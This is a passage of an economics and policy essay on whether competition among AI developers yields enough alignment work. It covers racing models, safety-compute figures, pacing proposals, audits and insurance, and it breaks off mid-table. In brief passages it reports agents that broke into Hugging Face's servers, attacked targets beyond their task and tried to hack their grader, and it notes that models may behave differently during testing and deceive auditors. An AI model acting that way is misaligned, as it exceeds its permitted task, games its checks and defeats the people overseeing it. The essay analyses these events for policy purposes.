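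Suppose the tax is −0.5, so that safety improves the product. At a safety level of 6, both companies score 53. If A moves up to 7, its score rises by half a point, which is worth $20 million and costs $5 million. Moving to 8 is worth another $20 million and costs another $15 million. Moving to 9 would cost another $25 million, so A stops at 8. B makes the same calculation, and the race has raised both companies' safety from 6 to 8.

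If the tax is 0.5 instead, the same arithmetic works in the other direction, and both companies end up at 4. Their scores are still tied, so neither has won any business from the other, and each has lost $20 million by being less safe than it wanted. If A alone went back to 6, it would save that $20 million but fall one point behind and lose $40 million.

The tax probably isn't the same at every level of safety. RLHF made models easier to sell, but later safety work can make them refuse harmless requests. Let the tax on the next bit of safety be

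(s − s\*) / 4,

which is negative below a level s\*, zero at s\* and positive above it. The company stops where the sales it would win or lose by moving further match the cost of moving away from 6:

10 × (s\* − s) = 10 × (s − 6), which gives s = (6 + s\*) / 2.

Racing therefore moves each company's safety spending halfway to s\* from the level the company would otherwise have chosen. If a lead in the score were worth three times as much, racing would move spending three quarters of the way.

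| Level s\* where the tax changes sign | Safety without a rival | Safety in the race | Safety when a lead is worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |

Competition raises safety if s\* is above the level a company would have chosen anyway, and lowers it if s\* is below. Fiercer competition strengthens either effect. In Armstrong's model, every unit of safety lowers the score by exactly one unit, so the tax is always positive and racing can only lower safety. Rosenblatt's argument depends on s\* being high. His critics can accept that the first few points of safety raise a company's score and still expect a race to reduce safety, because further points may lower the score.

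Alignment as a whole probably has no single s\*. It may be very high for factual accuracy but close to zero for a search for hidden behaviours. Customers would notice such a search only if it made the model three months late, and that delay would be a positive tax even if the search did no harm to the model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a careful company that could lose market share by taking longer to do extra testing. The same race could therefore make models more accurate but leave them less thoroughly searched. The measurements in "How alignment work can make a product better" suggest that the tax has been falling, which would raise s\*, but mostly for faults that developers already know how to find.

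*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model that favours competition and fits this condition. It studies firms that buy access to the same AI model and use it to serve their own customers. For example, the firms could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancellations. An agency that spends more on preventing such mistakes has lower costs and takes business from the others. Competition therefore generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, just as A and B both spend $20 million more than they would like when the tax is negative.

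Tsoy's assumptions almost guarantee a high s\*. In his model, extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, accidents hurt the firm that causes them, and catastrophic risks are excluded. He also found that the company supplying the model may invest too little in safety, because the agencies' fees don't cover the full benefit of that work. This is a problem for the market argument, since frontier developers are the suppliers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes a different approach and reaches a similar division, finding that fierce competition encourages safety for many kinds of accident but that companies neglect research on catastrophic ones.

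### Repeated play, reputation and agreements

In most of these models, developers choose only once, whereas real companies choose again every few months and can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of that research, and the disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

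When the risk is low, the companies always race. When it is high, racing breaks down and they can slow development to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, and which one does depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. This gives the market argument some unexpected support, because the restraint comes from self-interest alone. But the companies must believe that the risk is high, and they consider only their own lost profits.

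They must also be able to see what each other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model companies that each decide when to stop developing and cannot start again. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. The teams in Armstrong's model were safer when they knew less about how capable their rivals were, but they made only one decision, so they could not respond if a rival held back.

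Reputation also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Each company suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. Both race until disaster if the suspicion is strong, but will probably stop if it is weak. A company known for keeping its word on safety could therefore make its rivals more willing to slow down, an advantage that cannot arise in a one-off race. A reputation that wins contracts would also raise s\* for any kind of safety that customers can observe.

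Human players behave somewhat similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Responding in kind can sustain caution as well as recklessness, but a player who is behind has less reason to be patient.

An explicit agreement could change the companies' incentives. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Gan's model supports his point, because a company that had promised to go at the safer pace would gain by breaking its promise. If the companies face the same choice repeatedly, the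 threat of a renewed race can keep them to the agreement, provided that cheating is detected quickly. AI companies often keep their most capable models internal for a while before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

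## What companies have done under competition

The racing models predict that developers will maintain the kinds of safety their customers notice, neglect the rest more than they would like, and welcome a rule that also restrained their rivals. The strong version of the market argument predicts that safety work will grow without any law and that developers will see little need for one. The record of 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both predictions.

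### What developers spend on safety

Outsiders can see very little of what AI companies spend on safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, sorts the companies' costs into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. For Anthropic, it can't separate out staff costs. Epoch's 2025 figures for the company start from a press report that Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of nearly $10 billion.

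Anthropic published a more useful number in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that safety work used 6% of AI research compute during a single week in July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

The other recent figures come from separate sources and measure different things. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported how much compute OpenAI's new monitoring uses. Epoch's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, tracked Anthropic's compute spending. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, gave a figure for staff, and Mills (2026), in the Axios report *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, gave an industry-wide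 figure.

| | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of Anthropic's research computing | About 6% | Anthropic's estimate for 13–20 July 2026 |
| Extra computing for OpenAI's new safety monitoring | About 20% | OpenAI's statement, August 2026 |
| Engineers Anthropic will move to safety | More than 100 | Plan announced in November 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion in three months | Epoch AI, for the third quarter of 2026 |
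| Spending on scaling AI, all companies | More than $7 trillion over five years | Goldman Sachs forecast |

Anthropic is spending on computing at a rate of about $40 billion a year. If between a third and two thirds of that goes to research (a guess), its 6 percent for safety costs $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion a year, not counting salaries. That is much more than the roughly $25 million that Scott Alexander allowed for testing under the safety laws.

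The percentage depends heavily on what counts as safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish regular breakdowns of their computing use. They classify work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Under that rule, RLHF and nearly all of the ten papers on Rosenblatt's list count as capabilities research. Alignment work that is commercially valuable because it improves capabilities would therefore not count as safety spending. A company that instead counted everything that makes a model safer or more reliable could report a share several times as large without changing its work.

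OpenAI's 20 percent figure raises a similar problem, because monitoring agents while they work could count as either safety spending or an ordinary cost of running them. The figure is also a percentage added to the cost of other work, so it can't be compared with a percentage of research.

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That description fits the number of chips, but auditors have to rely on labels to know what the chips are used for. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could mislabel capabilities work, or do it on somebody else's computers, without intending to deceive anyone. They think thorough auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to check a limit on capabilities research, but the error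 would be about as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported.

The industry total invites a misleading comparison. Goldman's forecast works out at $1.4 trillion a year, and Anthropic's safety computing is about a tenth of 1 percent of that. But one company's research is in the numerator and the whole world's spending is in the denominator, including data centres that will mostly serve customers. An airline spends more on fuel than on inspections, and nobody concludes from this that it inspects too little. Whether developers underspend depends on what another dollar would achieve, and the ratio has no bearing on that. (Nor must the dollar come out of capabilities research, since a company could take computing from its customers instead, an option that Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models.)

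A series of figures from Anthropic would be more informative than one week in July, because it would show whether safety's share of computing was steady or falling. The company's computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year, so a steady 6 percent would mean that safety computing was growing about fourfold too. A falling share would suggest that competition was displacing safety work.

### Safety work that no law required

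Supporters of the market argument can point to a good deal of work that developers did before anyone required it. Anthropic has a large alignment team and released Petri, the auditing tool on which scores improved across most of the industry, for free. The team's web page, *Alignment*, lists reports on the company's own failures, including one from October 2026 about unintended actions by its models. In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers.

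Several states now require developers to describe their safety practices publicly, so a safety report published in 2026 is weaker evidence of voluntary effort than one from early 2025. But no law required Petri or OpenAI's pause.

No law required Anthropic to let METR assess how much AI was speeding up its research. AP (2026) reported from the findings that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which was awkward because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But Anthropic had the right to redact what METR wrote. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the details might help other developers go faster.

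In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains why companies do this work by describing a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" push the others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

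This is the best evidence so far of market demand for safety, but the demand comes from employees. Amodei says the same thing happens only sometimes with customers. The difference matters because employees can see things inside the company that customers can't. A researcher who works on hidden behaviours, for example, knows whether the team got the chips it was promised, and can leave if it didn't. Competition for talent could therefore lead companies to fund some of the work that never shows up in a product, as long as many of the best researchers are worried about the technology.

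Even some of the company's critics accept part of this. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long attack posted on LessWrong, grants that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the trick with job candidates but worries that some of them praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit. His larger objection is that Anthropic must stay near the front to influence its rivals, so it draws them into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top on safety. That is a bad trade if even the best safety practices to come out of it are inadequate.

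### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety research. It announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist.

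Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team never came close to getting the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI had promised it in 2023.

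The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing that OpenAI had in mid-2023. Suppose OpenAI had reserved a fifth of its 2023 capacity for the team every year, which is a generous reading. If its capacity tripled annually, as its spending on computing has roughly done, the team's share after t years would have been

20% / 3^t,

or 2.2 percent by mid-2025 and 0.7 percent by mid-2026.

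Competition probably wasn't the only cause of the team's end. Sutskever had helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman was back within days, so the team had already lost its protector when it lost access to chips. Still, the episode weakens the view that concern for their reputation will make companies keep their promises. OpenAI broke a public, numerical promise on the safety problem it had called most important, with no visible loss of customers. It did lose Leike to a competitor, which fits Amodei's account of the job market.

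By contrast, in August 2026 OpenAI accepted an overhead of about 20 percent for monitoring. The two percentages measure different things, but the monitoring dealt with agents that could embarrass the company immediately, while Leike's team was working on systems that did not exist yet.

Mills's Axios report, published on 22 September, describes the pressure from investors. Companies have to outpace their competitors to earn a return on trillions of dollars, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations that only ever-better models could justify. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that staff at the companies keep asking one another, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Others she quotes are more hopeful. Akshay Krishnaswamy of Palantir, a defence software company, thinks people can work out how to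 scale the models safely, and some, including Trump, point to the liability that companies face if they fail.

Mills's report is about incentives and opinions, and it doesn't show a company cutting a particular test to meet a deadline. But her description of the pressure has held up well. Anthropic went public in November, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a $1 trillion company that is losing allies who helped build it.

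### Developers ask for rules

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories expect AI to automate AI research soon, and fear that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They write that society may need more time, but that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

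The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. This request stops short of a mandate, and a holder of the middle version of the argument could sign it, since that version wants government to pay for tools. John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike left and has since moved to another developer, signed but added that companies should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily.

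The letter is also about speed, while the market argument is about spending. A company might fund alignment generously and still finish its next model before the research is ready. No company can secure more time for safety work by itself, because its rivals would use the same months to catch up. The letter is therefore strong testimony for the racing models, from people with good reason to know, but weaker evidence on whether alignment budgets are too small.

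Pacing also found support on the right. Samuel Hammond, the think-tank economist whose view of markets and alignment was hard to determine, defended it in the debate that followed. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), he expects automated research to produce capability gains at least daily that now take three to six months.

In June, Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws requiring transparency were no longer enough. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company on 8 September, and within days it went much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing far faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed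 themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with nearly the access of employees, limits on speed that developers in democracies would agree on with government help, and an attempt to coordinate with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with him.

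In the November essay he outlined a law. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or put one to use internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, or a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. He set out what Anthropic would do in the meantime, and the two lists do not match evenly:

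| What the law would require of everyone | What Anthropic is doing alone |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company with employee-like access | The same, already begun |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve later ones | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
| No model past certain levels of capability without matching safety and security | Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks; general release of new advanced models paused |

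Anthropic has fully adopted the practice of letting evaluators in, which does little to slow it relative to its rivals. A waiting period sets it back every time, and Anthropic offers 14 days, about a fifth of what it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step, so the gap may close. For now, that gap is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how competition affects a company that says it wants to be careful.

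### What the six-week delay achieves

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

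Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran the delay through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, the delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model understates the effect a little. The effect is small because the company's research continues while the training run waits. In the same model, a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

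Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is counting what the delay costs Anthropic and Lifland is estimating how much later the danger arrives. Six weeks without a new flagship model is expensive for a company with shareholders, but by Lifland's estimate it delays the danger by only a few days. That estimate leaves out the stated purpose of the delay, which was to make the model safer and harder to steal. A few weeks could matter a good deal for that, though nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether they did.

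Some people doubt that the delay was a sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that faking such a public pause would tempt somebody to blow the whistle. A third, Roger Dearnaley, pointed to sacrifices that are harder to fake, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the restraint is real but far too small. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

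The timing suggests that competition had eased a little. Dearnaley thinks Chinese developers have begun to fall behind because it is now harder for them to train on American models' outputs. On the same day as Amodei, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its own next model. Several of the racing models predict that a leader will slow down when its pursuers drop back or its closest rival slows too. That is some comfort because it means restraint is possible without a law, though one good Chinese model could end the conditions it depends on.

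### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks explains all these requests more simply, as regulatory capture. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had used the term for Amodei's proposed law, repeating a charge he had made against Anthropic a year earlier. If he is right, developers request rules as another way of competing, and their requests are not evidence of whether markets provide enough safety.

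The charge should be taken seriously, because large companies do gain from rules that small ones can't afford to follow. Critics can also point to Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in the autumn and is roughly what one would expect from a company protecting its own interests. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the bill would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

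The November proposal looks different. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes protecting companies that comply from lawsuits. A firm writing rules for its own comfort would be unlikely to forgo both limits on stricter state laws and protection from lawsuits. The proposal's duties would also fall first on the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic.

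*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes the stronger case about motive. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who suggested a coalition of AI developers to avert an arms race. The adviser recalled that Brockman kept returning to the question "How do we win?"

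Developers do not all want the same thing, as Brockman's record shows. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how he helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and set out to discourage AI regulation. Andreessen's firm was also a donor. By November 2026, Brockman and Altman were writing that there should be limits on how far AI may surpass people. The industry has funded both sides of the debate over regulation, which complicates the claim that it is trying to capture its regulator.

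A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still favour the safeguards it finds easiest to meet, so its sincerity doesn't show that a rule is good. Legislators therefore have reason to read each clause with Sacks's suspicion in mind. But his charge is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment is profitable, because a safety rule can hurt Anthropic's rivals only if safety costs them more than it earns.

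## Policies between the market and mandates

The market for alignment can fail in four ways. Buyers cannot see some kinds of quality, a developer cannot lose more than it owns, its rivals can use its research for free, and a developer that waits falls behind its competitors. Several proposals are meant to correct these failures without telling developers in detail how to make their models safe. Most would correct only one or two of them, and none would correct all four, even if it worked as its supporters hope.

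### Paying for the research

Rosenblatt's proposals mostly address research that also helps a developer's rivals. In the earlier example, none of the five developers would pay $50 million alone for a detection method worth $20 million to each. A grant of just over $30 million would persuade one of them to do the work, and all five would benefit if that developer published the results.

Under Rosenblatt's plan for computing credits, grants and preferential contracts, a firm could qualify by adopting the best alignment methods or by openly showing that it systematically tests new safety techniques. The second condition is better because officials would not have to know which method is best. If they had needed to choose one in 2023, they would probably have chosen RLHF, which the leading developers were already using.

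He also wants large numbers of AI agents to do alignment research, and thinks this would be worthwhile even if only about 1 percent of their output were useful. Running the agents may be cheap, but experts would still have to identify the useful results. If an expert needed two hours to judge each one, finding ten good results among a thousand would take 2,000 hours.

Rosenblatt's plan would require data centres on federal land, or built with federal money, to set aside a share of their computing for "capability-friendly" alignment research. Companies already have the most reason to fund this kind of alignment research, and a subsidy achieves nothing when it pays for work they would have done anyway. The share would do more good if it went to work with little commercial value, such as searches for hidden behaviour. Even then, a company could move its own chips from alignment to capabilities.

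This condition is the closest of his proposals to a mandate. A developer could avoid it by building on private land, just as it can turn down a government contract, but that would be harder if federal sites offer electricity and permits that are hard to get elsewhere. Compliance would also be difficult to check. Dean and Larsen thought that thorough auditing could limit the error in classifying a company's computing to about 6 percent, so a developer might meet a 5 percent requirement largely by relabelling.

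None of these payments changes what a company would lose in a disaster or what it gains by releasing a model first.

### Disclosure and private auditors

Disclosure laws and audits are meant to reveal quality that buyers cannot see. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, provides for incident reports, and protects whistleblowers. The law firm Steptoe reports that legislators dropped an earlier proposal for outside audits. A California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted amendments.

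The law requires a large developer to publish its framework and implement it, which can turn a company's promise into an obligation. OpenAI's promise of computing power for superalignment might have been harder to drop if it had appeared in such a framework. But each developer writes its own framework, and a company may promise less if it knows the promise will be binding. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025), which Anthropic spends on computing about every 13 minutes.

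Ball would add private, nonpartisan auditors, licensed by the government and subject to public oversight, to check developers' safety claims. A single federal law would combine these audits with disclosure rules like California's and replace the patchwork of state laws. In his May 2026 post about Mythos, Ball complained that the White House, without a formal process or any particular legal authority, had refused to let Anthropic share the model with more operators of critical infrastructure. He called this basically a licensing regime and thought federal policy was on course to be worse than it had been under Biden. Ball disclosed that he was an affiliate of Fathom, a nonprofit that has worked on state bills for such auditors, but said he had not helped draft the bills or lobbied for them.

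The auditors described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would interview staff and examine the inside of models, training processes, records of safety decisions and how a company divides its computing power. With that access, an auditor could find out whether a team searching for hidden behaviour actually received its chips, which customers cannot learn from using the product. Because models change constantly, each finding would state the conditions under which it held and would lapse when those conditions changed.

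The paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives the auditor more access and covers the whole company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A buyer who reads a favourable audit today therefore has to take some of it on trust.

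An honest company can also mislead an auditor if its model behaves differently during testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Licensing makes auditors more accountable, but nobody has yet invented a reliable method for them to use.

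Companies usually pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, and create a body to supervise auditors, like the one that supervises American accounting firms. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off on Enron's accounts, to show how much an auditor has to lose, but that risk didn't stop Arthur Andersen from signing. Brundage's many co-authors include Ball, and some of them also work for organisations that test or insure AI, so they have a stake in the idea.

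California has now adopted a mild version of the plan. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate expert auditors, and AB 1405, which sets up a public register. From 2029 only registered auditors may do the audits that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The official text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a designated auditor to charge the company market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. It also explicitly makes hiring one optional for developers.

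An earlier plan encouraged companies to volunteer by offering some legal immunity to developers that could prove they were meeting safety standards (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). Under the final law, an audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Dropping the immunity was probably right, because a developer that victims couldn't sue would have less to lose from any fault its auditor missed.

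Voluntary audits might still spread. If the safest developers hire auditors, buyers may grow suspicious of developers that don't, which gives the next safest a reason to hire auditors too. This should work for qualities that buyers want for themselves, but it will work less well for safeguards against biological attacks, whose victims would mostly be other people.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The act resembles the laws in California and New York but adds compulsory annual audits by independent outsiders (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). It is a light mandate because developers must let the auditors in but still choose their own safety methods.

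### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, up to the limit of what it owns. Their effect depends partly on what victims must prove. Under a negligence rule, a victim must show that the developer took too little care, and courts often judge this by what is normal in the industry. If no developer searches its models for a certain kind of hidden behaviour, a developer that skips the search may not count as negligent. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to search even when nobody else does.

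Ball thinks developers can't avoid lawsuits much longer. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he considers protecting companies that follow a regulator's or the industry's standards. He also suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each business customer, with the developer accepting more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. He intends the contracts for ordinary failures, and he writes that liability does little to prevent catastrophes because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. He thinks pooled insurance like the nuclear industry's may eventually help.

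Insurance can turn a remote loss into a bill that arrives every year. In its simplest form,

premium = (1 + markup) × chance of a claim × size of the claim.

Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5 percent chance each year of a $500 million claim, a careless one has a 2 percent chance, and the insurer charges the expected cost of claims plus 20 percent (all invented figures). The careful developer pays $3 million a year and the careless one $12 million, so the careless one would save $9 million a year in premiums by becoming careful. If the insurer can't tell them apart and has equal numbers of each, it charges both $7.5 million, and being careful no longer lowers a developer's premium.

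Insurers therefore need the same kind of test buyers lack, although they can afford much more thorough investigations than most customers can. LawAI adds that insurers can make safety standards a condition of cover, monitor their clients, and refuse to pay those who break the terms.

A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, is trying to build a business on this. In an essay called "Underwriting Superintelligence", its founders plan to combine a safety standard, audits against it, and insurance for companies that pass. The standard, AIUC-1, draws on existing government and industry frameworks and adds requirements for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, compares the idea to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia,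 which rewarded safer buildings.

AIUC's founders have picked the easier part of the problem, because a business that buys an AI agent already cares whether it makes expensive mistakes. Insurance adds to an incentive the business already has. Cristian Trout, who also works for AIUC, reaches a similar conclusion in the December 2025 paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He finds that insurers have the most room to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents whose victims are not customers, and less room to reduce harm from faulty products.

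But insurers don't want to cover those catastrophes. Trout's industry contacts told him that a few insurers might offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of roughly 6 to 10 percent of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. He expects insurers to refuse altogether if the limit is much above $500 million.

He therefore concludes that the government would have to make developers buy insurance, and that the details would decide whether it did any good:

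| | A requirement that would achieve little | The requirement Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and users of AI | The few companies at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many small harms, with catastrophes easily excluded | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Almost anyone, including a company's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers independent of the developer |

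To get around insurers' refusal, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together. He would also have the government threaten to force insurance companies into a joint pool if the developers didn't form one. The nuclear industry has examples of both. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and charges safer ones less. A mutual of AI developers would also have a reason to pay for safety research that all its members could use, which would help with the problem of rivals using a developer's research for free.

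A $2 billion policy would cover only 0.04 percent of the damage in the $5 trillion cyberattack, so insurance on this scale barely changes the cap on losses for a large developer. Trout expects most of the benefit to come from creating an institution with the money and expertise to study catastrophes before they happen. That is plausible, but it depends on the insurer wanting safety standards to rise. He warns that under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer could do better by keeping the industry's standards low, because its clients could then meet them more easily and escape liability, an incentive that strict liability would remove.

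Insurers also have a poor record with unforeseen dangers. They had not priced in the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long Covid-19 shutdowns. After the 2001 attacks, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the government intervened. Trout fairly points out that governments didn't foresee these events either.

### Sharing the bill for a rival's disaster

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a more radical plan. If a developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. American states already do something similar when an insurance company fails.

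Take five developers like Baker's, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster and $400 billion to lose. At present each has an expected loss of $40 million from its own mistakes. Under Friedman's plan, a disaster at any one of them would bankrupt the other four, so each would also have an expected loss of

4 × 1/10,000 × $400 billion = $160 million

from its rivals' mistakes. A method that halved everybody's risk would now save a developer $100 million instead of $20 million. If it cost $50 million to develop, one company would gladly pay for it and give it to the others.

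Friedman also expects developers to watch one another and to agree on safety practices and outside audits, which could slow a race. So his plan addresses more of the market's failures than any of the others.

It has serious weaknesses. In the example, one disaster would bankrupt the entire industry, and the victims would still receive only $2 trillion of the $5 trillion. Friedman accepts that it could be unwise to bankrupt even the company that caused the disaster if, say, it was close to a safety breakthrough, and he considers triggers short of bankruptcy. But the lower the trigger, the more a company can leave its rivals to pay for its carelessness.

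Friedman would set the shares by estimating riskiness from things like computing power, the number of parameters and revenue from AI. These measure a company's size better than its care, so a developer couldn't reduce its bill by searching its models more thoroughly. He also suggests exempting such agreements from competition law, but the exemption would need tight limits to stop developers from agreeing on prices. The plan would take effect only after a court held somebody liable.

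### What had become law or received funding

By December 2026, the states had acted on disclosure and auditing, while the other ideas were mostly still on paper.

| Policy | Failure it addresses | Position |
|---|---|---|
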